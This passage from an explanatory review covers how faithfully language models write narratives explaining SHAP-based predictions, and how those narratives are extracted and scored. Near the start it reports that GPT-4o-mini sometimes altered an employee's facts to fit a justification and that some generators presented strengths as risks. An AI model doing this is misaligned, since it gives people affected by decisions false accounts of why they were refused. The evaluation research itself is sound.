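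For a third of the students, all three listed features pushed the prediction towards passing, so the generator had no unfavourable feature to cite. A student could be very likely to pass and still have to attend remedial classes, because a 10% predicted risk of failing was enough. The prompt gave both the probability and the threshold, so an accurate narrative could have explained that the main factors were favourable and the threshold was strict. Ministral 14B and Mistral Large instead presented strengths as risks. For example, students who had never failed a class were told that their record showed they had "faced challenges in the past".

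GPT-4o-mini sometimes changed the facts about the person as well. In some employment narratives, it replaced the employee's value with the one most common among employees whom the model had approved, then explained that value instead. It told employees who had received job offers from other companies that they had received few, which "might suggest a lack of confidence in your current role". It did this in 6 of 38 cases when the prompt disclosed the protected attributes and in 20 of 38 when it did not. In these cases, GPT-4o-mini seems to have changed the facts to fit a reason.

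The generators made a different kind of error with health. According to the students' prompt, the prediction model had not used health, but three of the five generators still included it in explanations, as a cause of the decision when it was poor or as a strength when it was good. GPT-4o-mini mentioned it in 27.9% of narratives about students in poorer health and in 1.8% of the others, and nearly half of these mentions presented health as affecting the outcome. One student read that very bad health "can significantly affect your ability to focus". This assumption is reasonable on its own, but in an explanation of a prediction it also implies that health contributed to the prediction, which contradicts the prompt.

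The audit covers only unfavourable decisions, so it is hard to tell whether a generator calls a feature harmful because the feature sounds harmful or because the text has to justify a refusal. The researchers found examples of both in the narratives, but their data don't show whether generators make the opposite mistake for approved applicants and present a weakness as a strength.

### How errors blind to group membership fall unequally

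A generator can treat two groups identically and still misinform one of them more often. In the sample, 53% of the women but only 26% of the men had one to five years of work experience. Suppose GPT-4o-mini reversed this feature at the observed rate of 37 in 39, or 95%, regardless of sex. About half of the women (0.53 × 0.95) and a quarter of the men (0.26 × 0.95) would then read something false about their experience.

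The measured results show a similar gap. GPT-4o-mini gave the correct direction for the most important feature to 37% of women and 70% of men. These figures also include errors about other features, so they don't match the calculation exactly. Young employees were similarly affected, because 69% of those aged 21 to 30 had one to five years of experience, compared with 16% of older employees. Accuracy was 34% for the younger group and 67% for the older group.

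To test whether the generator was reacting to age itself, the researchers presented the young employees as older and left the rest of each profile unchanged. Accuracy went from 34% to 32%, so the label made practically no difference. The same kind of mechanism affected ranks. GPT-4o-mini put the checking account first in credit narratives whatever its real rank. Because the checking account was the top feature for 57% of men but only 38% of women, the model misidentified the most important feature more often for women.

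Hiding the protected attributes can't prevent errors that depend on other features, and it sometimes led to more errors. GPT-4o-mini gave 95.6% of women's feature values correctly when the prompt disclosed the attributes but 84.2% when it didn't, mainly because it replaced more values. The audit found 19 statistically significant differences in faithfulness, either between groups or between versions of the prompt. The researchers could not identify a mechanism for six of them.

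Group labels affected what the narratives included and how positive they sounded, even when the generators were accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a statement that race and gender had played no role to 38% of narratives for non-white law school applicants and 12% of those for white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the share fell from 38% to 10%. The statement was correct according to the prompt, but it used some of the 250-word limit. Narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three when the prompt disclosed race and 28.0% when it didn't. GPT-4.1 used a slightly less positive tone for boys than for girls (0.37 against 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1), and the gap disappeared when the prompt left out their sex.

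### What the gap between generators implies for newer models

None of the 19 differences in faithfulness involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1, the two most expensive generators in the audit. Van den Bulck and colleagues expect faithfulness to keep improving, which seems likely for ordinary tables. Stronger models than these two already exist, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made few sign errors. GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current generators.

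The gap doesn't show that larger models rely less on background knowledge, because the five generators differ in maker, age and training as well as price. Most research on knowledge conflicts finds that larger models rely on it more. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models a false statement, such as one naming London as the capital of Poland, followed by a question about it. Larger models tended to give the remembered answer more often, with a correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance on memory. One reason is that small models often had no correct answer to remember. A large generator has more background knowledge to draw on, but it may also be better at recognising when the prompt calls for something else.

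Training after the initial phase can affect a model's reliance on remembered answers more than its size does. This training raised that reliance by about 21 percentage points in the instruction-tuned Ministral models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, and lowered it by about 13 in the Qwen3 family. Wording can have an even larger effect, as rephrasing the question shifted one Qwen3 model's reliance on memory by 95 points. Van den Bulck and colleagues used a single prompt template, so their ranking of generators might change with a different one.

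High accuracy on ordinary tables is also weak evidence of accuracy on unusual ones. The generators in the reversed-table experiment got 96% or more of the signs right on ordinary tables, yet changed 15% to 31% of the reversed signs back. The problem was milder in the audit, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 described the three misleading credit values correctly in 80% to 94% of cases. Some of their few errors therefore fell on the rows where a reader most needs an accurate report of the table. The reversed-table experiment used models from 2024, and repeating it with current ones would test this more directly than averaging over more ordinary cases.

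Small generators will probably stay in use. A generator needs at least part of a person's profile to write a narrative, and a bank or school that does not want to send such data to an outside company may prefer a model it can run itself. In the audit, the models suited to running in-house were less faithful. Paying for a better generator did not remove every problem either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounted for 17 of the 34 significant differences in which features the narratives mentioned. Only the two most expensive generators showed no significant difference between groups, and only when the protected attributes were withheld. With 100 cases per dataset, the audit could have missed small differences.

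## Extracting the claims with a second language model

The audit by Van den Bulck and colleagues produced 2,000 narratives for a single version of the prompt. Few research groups could check that many by hand. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues automated the checking with an extraction model, a second language model that turns each narrative into a small table of claims. A simple program can then compare this table with the input table.

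### The procedure

The extraction prompt contains the narrative, a description of the dataset and the prediction task, and the names and descriptions of all the prediction model's features. It also fixes the format of the output, known as a schema. For each feature that the narrative mentions, the extraction model returns four items:

- Rank: the feature's place in the order of importance that the narrative implies, regardless of direction.
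- Sign: +1 if the narrative describes the feature as raising the predicted chance, −1 if it describes the feature as lowering it.
- Value: the number that the narrative gives for the feature, or null if it gives none.
- Assumption: one sentence stating the reason that the narrative offers, or null if it offers none.

He and Martens print the full wording of a similar prompt. If the narrative describes a value only with a word such as "many" or "often", the model has to return null instead of guessing a number. It has to phrase each assumption as a general statement that someone could fact-check without reading the narrative, and must not make up a reason where the narrative gives none.

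This is the correct extraction for the constructed student narrative. Ranks start at 1 here, although the published schema counts from 0.

| Feature | Rank | Sign | Value | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past failures | 1 | −1 | 2 | Gaps in earlier material make later material harder to follow. |
| Going out | 2 | −1 | 5 | Late nights cut into study. |
| Absences | 3 | −1 | 10 | Missed lessons are hard to make up. |
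| Study time | 4 | +1 | null | null |

Five of these entries differ from the input table: three ranks, the sign for going out and the number of absences. The extraction is still correct, because it is meant to reproduce the narrative, including its mistakes. The narrative never explicitly ranks absences third, but it lists them between "the second" and "last" of four features, so they must be third.

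Both published prompts allow null for values and assumptions but not for ranks and signs. If a narrative's only statement about study time were that it "also played a part", the extraction model would still have to choose +1 or −1 for the sign, and the program would treat that guess as a claim. Allowing null in all four fields would separate vague wording from errors.

### Why the extraction model must not receive the input table

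An extraction model that also received the input table might return 12 absences, the true number, instead of the 10 in the narrative. The program would then miss the error. The model might also take a value for study time from the table, although the narrative doesn't give one. Van den Bulck and colleagues therefore withhold the correct answers from their extraction model and use them only for the comparison.

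The feature list can also reveal answers. If it contained only the four features of the input table, sorted by importance, the extraction model could copy the ranks from the list. Listing all the features in a neutral order, such as the dataset's column order, avoids this.

Background knowledge can still influence the extraction model when the table is withheld. Suppose an accurate narrative says that going out very often raised the student's chance. The model might return −1 because common sense suggests a negative effect, just as generators sometimes reverse counterintuitive signs. The program would then report an error that the narrative doesn't contain.

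### What the validation tests show

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested whether their extraction model, GPT-4o, could tell narratives with correct ranks and signs from faulty ones. They produced 60 faulty narratives by shuffling the SHAP values among the four features in each input table and having GPT-4o write from the shuffled tables. The check flagged all 60. They drew the correct narratives from 60 written by humans, of which the check had flagged 7 rightly and 1 wrongly. They assumed that the 52 unflagged narratives were correct, so the check passed 52 of the 53 correct narratives.

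These are good results from a small test. With no misses in 60 cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%, and with one false alarm in 53, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 10%. The researchers call for more thorough experiments.

The test was also fairly easy. Any shuffle that changes the table gives at least two features the wrong rank, and the check had to detect only one error per narrative. A human writer may make a single error, which is easier to miss. The perfect score on shuffled tables is therefore weak evidence that all 52 unflagged human narratives were correct.

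The test also does not show whether GPT-4o extracts counterintuitive signs accurately. If it had changed such a sign to the intuitive one, the wrong ranks would still have revealed that the narrative was faulty. The reversed-table experiment used the same extraction model to count how many signs the generators had changed back, so some of those changes could in principle be extraction errors.

The test didn't cover values or assumptions. The only evidence about assumptions is the random sample of 50, of which 3 were really statements about the data. That suggests around 6% of the entries in this field belong elsewhere, though with so small a sample the share could easily be twice as high. The sample doesn't show how many assumptions the extraction model missed or made up.

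Van den Bulck and colleagues checked extraction more directly, by comparing 100 extractions with their narratives by hand, five chosen at random for each combination of generator and dataset. They found 94 extractions fully correct. The other six contained three wrong values, one wrong sign, one wrong choice of the three main features and one overlooked probability. Because each extraction covered every feature in the dataset, the error rate per entry was far below 6%. They used Grok 4.20 from xAI, which made none of the five generators, as the extraction model. They chose an outside provider because language models tend to favour text from their own family.

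They also confirmed that extraction errors did not cause any of the statistically significant differences they reported. This guards against false findings, but they acknowledge that an extraction model could still hide real differences by overlooking errors.

### Where extraction goes wrong

He and Martens used extraction inside a system that repairs faulty narratives over several rounds. In one experiment, five language models each worked on the same 100 narratives for up to ten rounds, and 27 of the resulting 500 narratives still appeared faulty at the end. The researchers read these 27 and attributed 23 to extraction mistakes, meaning that those narratives were at least arguably faithful.

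Most of these mistakes came from ambiguous wording about importance. One football narrative presented four features in the correct order, starting with the lack of goals as the most influential factor. Next, possession "slightly" improved the team's odds, attempts on goal gave a "minor" boost and fouls "hurt their chances". Fouls come last in this order, but a reader who goes by the wording may rank them second, since "hurt" sounds stronger than "slightly" or "minor". The extraction was correct for another version of the narrative, which described possession as "the second most impactful factor" and fouls as "the fourth factor".

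The extraction model can also be right to rank features by a narrative's wording rather than by their order. In a student narrative, the features again appeared in the correct order, but the sentence about the last one, past failures, began with "most critically". The model ranked failures second and going out last. He and Martens consider this extraction correct because the phrase misstates how important failures were.

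If the extraction model misnames a feature, for example by writing "nights out" for "going out", the program can't find the matching row. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues don't score unknown features, so they would miss any error in the narrative's claims about a misnamed one. Van den Bulck and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the model a template that lists every feature name. For each feature, the model marks whether the narrative mentions it and fills in the value.

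Results also vary between extraction models. He and Martens had five models extract the same 100 narratives five times each, at the setting that minimises random variation. Average rank accuracy ranged from 86.3% with Llama 3.3 70B to 91.1% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 90.5% in every run, while with Llama it ranged from 84.7% to 87.5%. Value accuracy was about 99% with all five models. A difference of a few points in rank accuracy between two generators therefore means little if different extraction models were used to score them.

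### Voting over several extraction models

As a remedy, He and Martens had all five models independently extract the claims from each narrative. Their program discarded extractions with wrong feature names, kept the most common set of features, and took a majority vote on each rank, sign and value. In a tie, it used whichever answer came first.

Voting among extraction models gave higher measured accuracy than using a single one in 19 of 25 versions of the repair system, lower accuracy in 5 and the same accuracy in 1. Llama benefited most. DeepSeek did worse with voting in three of its five versions, probably because it was already the best at extraction and weaker models could outvote it.

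Voting works best when the models make unrelated mistakes, but an ambiguous phrase can mislead several of them in the same way. In the versions that used Claude to write the narratives, 18 extraction mistakes survived the vote:

| Models with the correct answer | Cases |
|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 10 |
| 1 of 5 | 4 |
| None | 4 |

In 14 of the 18 cases, at least one model was right but outvoted. DeepSeek was among the correct models in 13 of those. He and Martens suggest dropping weak models from the vote or running DeepSeek several times. A close vote also helps identify a passage that a person should read.

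The gains are hard to interpret because the accuracy figures come from the extraction models themselves. A rise could mean fewer false alarms or more missed errors. He and Martens did not look for missed errors, partly because there were too many unflagged narratives to read and partly because Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had found no misses. Voting on assumptions would be harder, since five models can word the same reason differently, and a program would first have to match the sentences by meaning.

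### What the schema leaves out

A schema with one assumption per feature suits the constructed student narrative, which gives at most one reason for each. Other narratives will not fit as well:

| Statement in a narrative | What the schema does with it |
|---|---|
| "Past failures leave gaps in knowledge and also lower a student's confidence." | Squeezes two assumptions into one sentence, or loses one |
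| "Going out often and missing lessons together suggest fading interest." | Files a claim about a combination under one feature, or repeats it under both |
| "The final year is harder than the years before it." | Has no place for it |
| "The model has learned that failures signal weak foundations." | Probably shortens it to "Failures signal weak foundations" |

The last row is the most troublesome. He and Martens prompt the extraction model for a general statement that makes sense without the narrative, which makes it more likely to drop the words "the model has learned". An unsupported claim about the model then looks like an ordinary assumption.

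Some schemas have no field for assumptions. Van den Bulck and colleagues extract the predicted probability, the three main features and every other feature that the narrative mentions, but not the reasons it gives. The scoring in *xains*, a software package that generates and grades narratives, also seems to leave out assumptions. Its documentation includes a narrative in which a loan applicant's debt-to-income ratio of 0.41 signals that debts "consume a meaningful portion of earnings". The narrative receives perfect scores for signs, values and ranks and a hallucination count of zero, but none of the five scores evaluates the added interpretation.

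### Splitting the text into small claims

The alternative is to list every claim in the text without deciding in advance what they will be about. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) popularized this approach in *FActScore*. They split biographies written by language models into atomic facts, short sentences that each contain one piece of information, and checked each fact against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and 40% mixed supported and unsupported facts.

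One sentence of the student narrative splits into four claims:

1. Going out was the second most important factor in this prediction.
2. This student's value for going out is 5 out of 5.
3. Going out lowered this student's predicted chance of passing.
4. Late nights cut into study.

A second reason, or a reason tied to no feature, would add another line. The labels need changing, though, because Min and colleagues marked relevant facts as either supported or not supported. That would put claims 3 and 4 in the same class, although the input table contradicts claim 3 and has no bearing on claim 4. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), which evaluates answers written from retrieved documents, has the three labels needed for narratives: supported, contradicted and not enough information. However, its splitting prompt has the model leave out hedges, which the claims in a narrative should keep.

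Splitting can also remove context that a claim needs. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a podcast about electric vehicles on which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulations. Shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", the claim could appear false if Smith opposes regulation of healthcare. Similarly, a narrative might contradict the input table by saying "going out lowered this student's predicted chance". If this is shortened to "going out lowers students' chances", it becomes a claim about the world, which research on students might support.

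The opposite risk is splitting a text into too many claims. Metropolitansky and Larson note that splitting has no natural end, since a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California also implies that California exists. Such trivial claims are nearly always true, so including them would inflate a narrative's accuracy. Over-splitting can also count one point several times. In *SA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents reproduce research papers, an agent extracted three claims about one component of a neural network. A reviewer merged them because programmers would implement all three together.

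*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) deals with these problems by attaching qualifiers, such as a time, place or cause, to a short core fact. For example, "France has a population of 64.5 million" is a core fact, and "as of 2026" and "excluding overseas departments" are its qualifiers. A wrong year then counts as one error and doesn't make the whole statement false. On 157 biographies, the method's scores correlated at about 0.9 with human scores, though an older method that uses only core facts did nearly as well. For narratives, the core fact could be that going out lowered the chance, with its rank and the reason as qualifiers. The reason would have its own label but stay attached to the report it explains.

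Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, puts square brackets around words it inferred from context, so that a checker can see what the text didn't state. It also looks for sentences in which a fact and the author's interpretation are hard to tell apart. If the context doesn't settle the meaning, Claimify discards the whole sentence. That is sensible in fact-checking but too strict for narratives, where it would discard a clear report whenever the same sentence contained an ambiguous "because".

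The completeness of such lists depends on the text and the model. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 extracted claims from 15 responses by hand. All but one matched the response, 397 made sense on their own, and the extraction missed only 3 claims. In *Peerify* (2026), three methods for extracting claims from peer reviews found only 54–76% of the claims they should have found, although 87–89% of the claims they extracted were right.

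A fixed schema and an open list can be used together. The schema suits ranks, signs and values, because its entries line up with the rows of the input table. The open list suits all other claims, provided that each item records any hedge, the exact words it came from and the names of any features it concerns.

### How to validate an extraction model

The most informative test is to plant known errors in the narratives. The tester starts with narratives that a person has confirmed to be correct and changes one detail in each copy by swapping two ranks, reversing a sign or altering a number. To test the extraction of assumptions, the tester adds a second reason for the same feature, a reason that combines two features, a reason tied to no feature, or a claim about what the model has learned. The tester then knows exactly what the extraction should contain. Shuffling an input table doesn't give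 this certainty, because the generator may change a sign back. The test set should also include accurate narratives with counterintuitive signs, to show whether the extraction model changes those signs.

Planted errors may be cleaner than real ones, so the next step is to check a random sample of real extractions by hand. The sample has to include narratives in which the program found no errors, since missed errors can only be there. The checkers should compare each extraction with the narrative, not the input table, and shouldn't know which model produced it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) took this last precaution when three annotators judged claims from four splitting methods. Practice also helps. When Metropolitansky and Larson had three people mark which sentences contained factual claims, agreement among them rose from 0.44 at the start of practice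 to 0.72 by the last round, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Anyone comparing extraction models should give them all the same prompt. *CREDENCE* (2026) found that using a different prompt for each model had created an unfair gap of up to 0.14 on a quality score.

The results should give misses and false alarms separately for reported claims and for assumptions:

| | Miss | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
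| Reported claims | The narrative gives 10 absences instead of 12, and the extraction gives 12 | The narrative correctly says that going out raised the chance, and the extraction gives −1 |
| Assumptions | The narrative gives a reason that the extraction leaves out | The extraction contains a reason that the narrative doesn't give, or lists a statement about the data as an assumption |

Each rate needs to be measured on enough cases. To show with reasonable confidence that an extraction model misses fewer than 1% of wrong signs, a tester would need to plant about 300 sign errors, and the model would have to catch them all. A single overall accuracy figure would hide a serious weakness. In the student example, a model that returned null for every assumption would still fill 13 of the 16 fields correctly.

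## Scoring the reported claims against the input

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues score the extracted claims on rank, sign and value agreement, using one formula for all three:

agreement = number of correct answers ÷ number of features for which the narrative gives an answer

An answer is correct if it matches the input table. The constructed student narrative scores as follows:

| Feature | Rank | Sign | Value |
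|---|---|---|---|
| Past failures | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Going out | 2 instead of 4 | − instead of + | Correct |
| Absences | 3 instead of 2 | Correct | 10 instead of 12 |
| Study time | 4 instead of 3 | Correct | Not given |
| Agreement | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

Guessing would earn some of these points. A random order puts one feature in its correct place on average, however long the list is, so the expected rank agreement is 0.25 with four features and 0.125 with eight. Randomly guessed signs would score 0.5 on average.

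### Missing and rounded values

The narrative gives no number for study time, so the formula above leaves that feature out of value agreement, and the score is 2/3. He and Martens count a missing value as correct, which raises the score to 3/4. An evaluator who wanted a number for every feature could count it as an error, which would lower the score to 2/4.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues let the generator choose which values to state because a narrative full of numbers is harder to read. That is a good reason not to penalise missing values, but counting them as correct can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a generator states values for only one feature in five and gets half of them wrong. Its value agreement is 0.5 if the evaluator leaves out the missing values, and 0.9 if the evaluator counts them as correct. A narrative without any numbers would score 1 if missing values count as correct.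 If they are left out, the formula would divide zero by zero, so the evaluator should report that there was nothing to score.

The averaging method can also change the result. Suppose one narrative states a single value correctly and another states four values, two of them correctly. Averaging the two narratives' scores gives each narrative equal weight and yields 0.75. Pooling the claims gives each stated value equal weight and yields three correct out of five, or 0.60.

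The formula also gives every wrong number the same penalty, whether the narrative reports 10 absences or 100 instead of 12. It may count "about 57" as wrong if the table has 57.2. A fairer rule would accept any number that is correct at the precision the narrative uses.

### Why one misplaced feature causes three rank errors

The student narrative ranks the feature "going out" second instead of last, which pushes two other features down a place, so one mistake causes all three rank errors. Similarly, swapping two features always causes two errors. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues therefore advise caution in interpreting rank agreement and suggest Kendall's tau as a possible alternative.

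Kendall's tau compares features in pairs:

tau = (pairs in the correct order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

Four features form six pairs. The student narrative orders four of them correctly and wrongly places going out above absences and above study time, so tau is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. The measure runs from −1 for a completely reversed order to 1 for a perfect one, and random orders average 0. It separates some cases that rank agreement treats as equal:

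| Order in the narrative | Rank agreement | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, absences, study time, going out (correct) | 1 | 1 |
| Failures, absences, going out, study time | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Absences, failures, study time, going out | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Failures, going out, absences, study time (student narrative) | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Going out, failures, absences, study time | 0 | 0 |
| Going out, study time, absences, failures | 0 | −1 |

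The last two narratives both have a rank agreement of 0, but one misplaces a single feature while the other reverses the whole order.

Tau can only compare features that appear in both orders, so it misses features that a narrative may promote from outside the table's top ranks. An evaluator would have to count these features separately. In the audit by Van den Bulck and colleagues, 82% of rank mistakes were reorderings of the correct three features, so tau would capture most of the mistakes.

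### Weighting errors by SHAP size

Neither measure weights features by importance. In the table above, swapping the two most important features changes the scores as much as swapping the two least important ones. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues mention weighting as another possible extension.

For signs, the simplest weight is the absolute SHAP value. For the four listed features, these values sum to 0.14 + 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.26. The narrative reverses only the sign of the smallest, so its weighted sign agreement is 0.24/0.26 = 0.92, compared with 0.75 unweighted. If it had reversed the sign of past failures instead, the weighted score would be 0.12/0.26 = 0.46. For ranks, an evaluator can weight each pair of features by the difference between their absolute SHAP values. This raises the student narrative's tau from 0.33 to 0.68, because the features it put in the wrong order were close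 in importance.

Weighting makes sense for measuring how well a narrative conveys the overall prediction, but it is less suitable for measuring how badly an error could mislead someone. The student narrative presents going out as the second most important factor, so a reader will take the false statement about it seriously, whatever the feature's weight in the table. Students can also change how often they go out but can't undo past failures, so they may act on the feature with the smallest SHAP value. Reporting both weighted and unweighted scores avoids choosing between them, and a large gap shows that the errors fall mainly on minor features.

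### Coverage

The one-sentence narrative "The student's 2 past failures were the most important factor and lowered the chance of passing" scores 1 on rank, sign and value agreement, although it leaves out three of the four required features. A generator could therefore improve its scores by leaving features out. Coverage, the share of required features that a narrative mentions, reveals such omissions and is 1/4 in this example.

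Coverage can also take SHAP size into account. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, describe a system that explains predictions of death among patients with acute heart failure. They measure the share of total SHAP size that belongs to the features a narrative mentions, which would be 0.14/0.26 = 0.54 for the one-sentence narrative. They also use a stricter completeness score that counts a feature only if the narrative gives its name, value and direction correctly. The full student narrative mentions every feature, so its coverage is perfect, but its completeness is 1/4 because past failures is the only feature whose value and direction are both correct.

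The two measures also differed on real output. Over 30 narratives generated from the same data, coverage by SHAP size averaged 0.94 and completeness averaged 0.72. Wrong or missing details account for only part of this gap. Leaving out a minor feature barely lowers the first score but lowers the second as much as any other omission. Also, the generator always used one fixed set of SHAP values, while the researchers scored each narrative against a newly calculated set. The sets were very similar, but their differences may explain some apparent errors.

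The most harmful omission is usually the main reason for the decision. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) examined a narrative about a person with an income of $92,000 who asked to borrow the same amount. The prediction model gave a 94% chance of default, and the size of the loan was by far the largest factor, but the narrative never mentioned it. Instead, it attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to fund a venture, all of which had lowered the predicted risk. It correctly described only the effect of renting a home, so its sign agreement was 1/4. If it had mentioned only renting, its sign agreement would have been perfect, but the applicant would still not have learned the main reason. The generator was a small, 2.7-billion-parameter model, and the researchers stress that one case can't show how often such failures happen.

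Omissions were rare in the audit by Van den Bulck and colleagues. Four of the five generators mentioned at least 97% of the three main features, and Ministral 14B mentioned 94%. Coverage probably matters more with longer tables, or when a developer selects narratives for their accuracy.

### When one error should fail a narrative

Average scores can look excellent even when many narratives contain an error. He and Martens began their experiments with 100 narratives that had average scores of 0.90 for rank, 0.96 for sign and 0.99 for value. Their check still found at least one error in 31 of them. (They had deliberately chosen the weakest of four batches, to leave room for improvement.)

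The same arithmetic applies to signs alone. Suppose a generator describes four features per narrative and gets 98% of the signs right. The share of narratives with a reversed sign is then 8% if no narrative has more than one error, and 2% if errors always occur four at a time. For a lender that sends out 10,000 refusals, between 200 and 800 applicants would receive a false statement about what helped or hurt them. The average accuracy doesn't determine where in this range the number falls, so an evaluator should also report the share of narratives without any errors.

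Some researchers use an all-or-nothing rule to decide which texts to accept. Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks: the narrative may mention only features from the prompt, every direction must be correct, and the most important feature must appear. If any check fails, they would replace the narrative with text from a fixed template. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) uses a stricter rule for selecting training texts. The baseline, the cited contributions and the remainder must add up to the stated prediction, and every number in the text must be traceable to that calculation. Checking the sum can catch a wrong SHAP value that sounds reasonable, but only in explanations that state SHAP values.

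One reversed sign seems a good enough reason to reject a narrative written for the person concerned, because that person would read the opposite of what the table shows. A rank error is a weaker reason, because two features may have nearly equal SHAP values and extraction models often misjudge ranks when the wording is vague. A strict rule for ranks would therefore reject many acceptable narratives. Average scores are more useful for comparing generators, since they also distinguish a narrative with one error from one with six.

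### Published scores

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues published the first baseline for these three scores in December 2024. Each score is for 60 narratives about four features each, and the ranges cover four runs:

| Writer | Rank agreement | Sign agreement | Value agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.88–0.91 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mistral Large (2024) | 0.84–0.87 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.98–0.99 |
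| Llama 3 70B | 0.82–0.83 | 0.96 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Humans | 0.94–0.97 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.93–0.95 |

The human writers, who were members of the research team, did better on rank than most of the generators but worse on values. Rounding may explain part of the difference in values, because the researchers asked the human writers to avoid exact decimal numbers. The human texts stayed the same in all four runs, so the ranges in the last row can only come from the extraction model. Extraction alone moved rank agreement by about three points, as much as some of the gaps between generators.

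The preprint also gives separate scores for each dataset, but these are unreliable. The football and student figures are identical to the last digit, and they can't both be right. Together with the credit figures, they would give the human writers an average rank agreement of 0.98, but it is at most 0.97 in the overall results.

He and Martens provide scores for newer generators. The table below shows first drafts, before any revision, of 100 narratives per generator about four features each:

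| Generator | Rank agreement | Sign agreement | Value agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

These numbers show no clear progress since 2024, but the two studies are hard to compare. He and Martens used two more datasets and counted missing values as correct. Each model also extracted the claims from its own narratives, so Llama's low rank score reflects weak extraction as well as weak writing. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

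Rank agreement depends heavily on the number of features. When He and Martens had an older DeepSeek model write about eight features instead of four, rank agreement fell from 0.85–0.91 to 0.66–0.78, depending on the extraction model, while sign agreement stayed at 0.94–0.96. The audit by Van den Bulck and colleagues scored only three features, so its rank scores, from 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.92 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, are not directly comparable with either set.

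### Perfect agreement with an imperfect table

A narrative with perfect scores and full coverage agrees with its input table, but the table may still describe the prediction model badly. Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP with LIME, another attribution method, which fits a simple linear model to the prediction model's behaviour around a single case. They applied both to the same credit model and ranked the features by their average importance over many applicants. The two top-ten lists shared eight features, but Kendall's tau for those eight was only 0.43, which means the methods ordered 8 of the 28 pairs differently. LIME's most important feature came eleventh under SHAP. A narrative that perfectly matched one of these rankings would get a mediocre score against the other.

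Checking a narrative against the prediction model itself requires running the model. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, treat SHAP output as evidence that can suggest a claim but can't confirm it. Their system splits a draft explanation into claims and tests each one by changing the relevant inputs and checking whether the model's decision changes as the claim implies. It removes or rewrites the claims that fail.

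A language model derived five predictions from each finished explanation about what the explained model would do in altered situations. Each explanation's score depended on how many of these predictions came true when the explained model was run. The test cases came from Crafter, a survival game. Predictions based on the system's explanations were correct 46% of the time, compared with 20% for the best alternative. Explanations from a language model without the extra checks scored 0.99 for fluency, but only 14% of the predictions based on them were correct.

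Kim and colleagues note that an explanation describing a few simple behaviours may make predictions easier than one describing a broad strategy, so they also score how informative each explanation is. They also found that, with familiar tabular data, a language model may use general knowledge about borrowers to guess what a credit model will do, even if the explanation is useless.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, correct for such guessing by having language models make each prediction twice, with and without the explanation. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

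gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30 = 30%. The researchers tested 18 language models that explained their own answers, using 7,000 pairs of cases that differed in at most two features. The gains ranged from 11% to 37%, but 5–15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the answer wrong.

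The same test could be used on SHAP narratives. A predicting model could take the student's data, the 43% prediction and the narrative, and estimate the random forest's prediction for a similar student who goes out less. The random forest's actual output would be the correct answer. But a low gain would not show that the narrative had misreported its table, because SHAP values don't measure how the prediction changes when a feature changes.

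## Scoring the assumptions

An evaluator can't tell from the input table whether an assumption is true, so they need another standard. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues wanted a score that a program could compute without human help. They tried perplexity, which measures how improbable a string of text is under a language model, reasoning that an unreasonable assumption should be less probable than a reasonable one.

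### How perplexity works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a string of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the last probability is 0.001 instead, the product is 1/8,000 and the perplexity is 20, five times as high. In a string of 30 tokens, the same drop in one token's probability would raise the perplexity by only about 17%.

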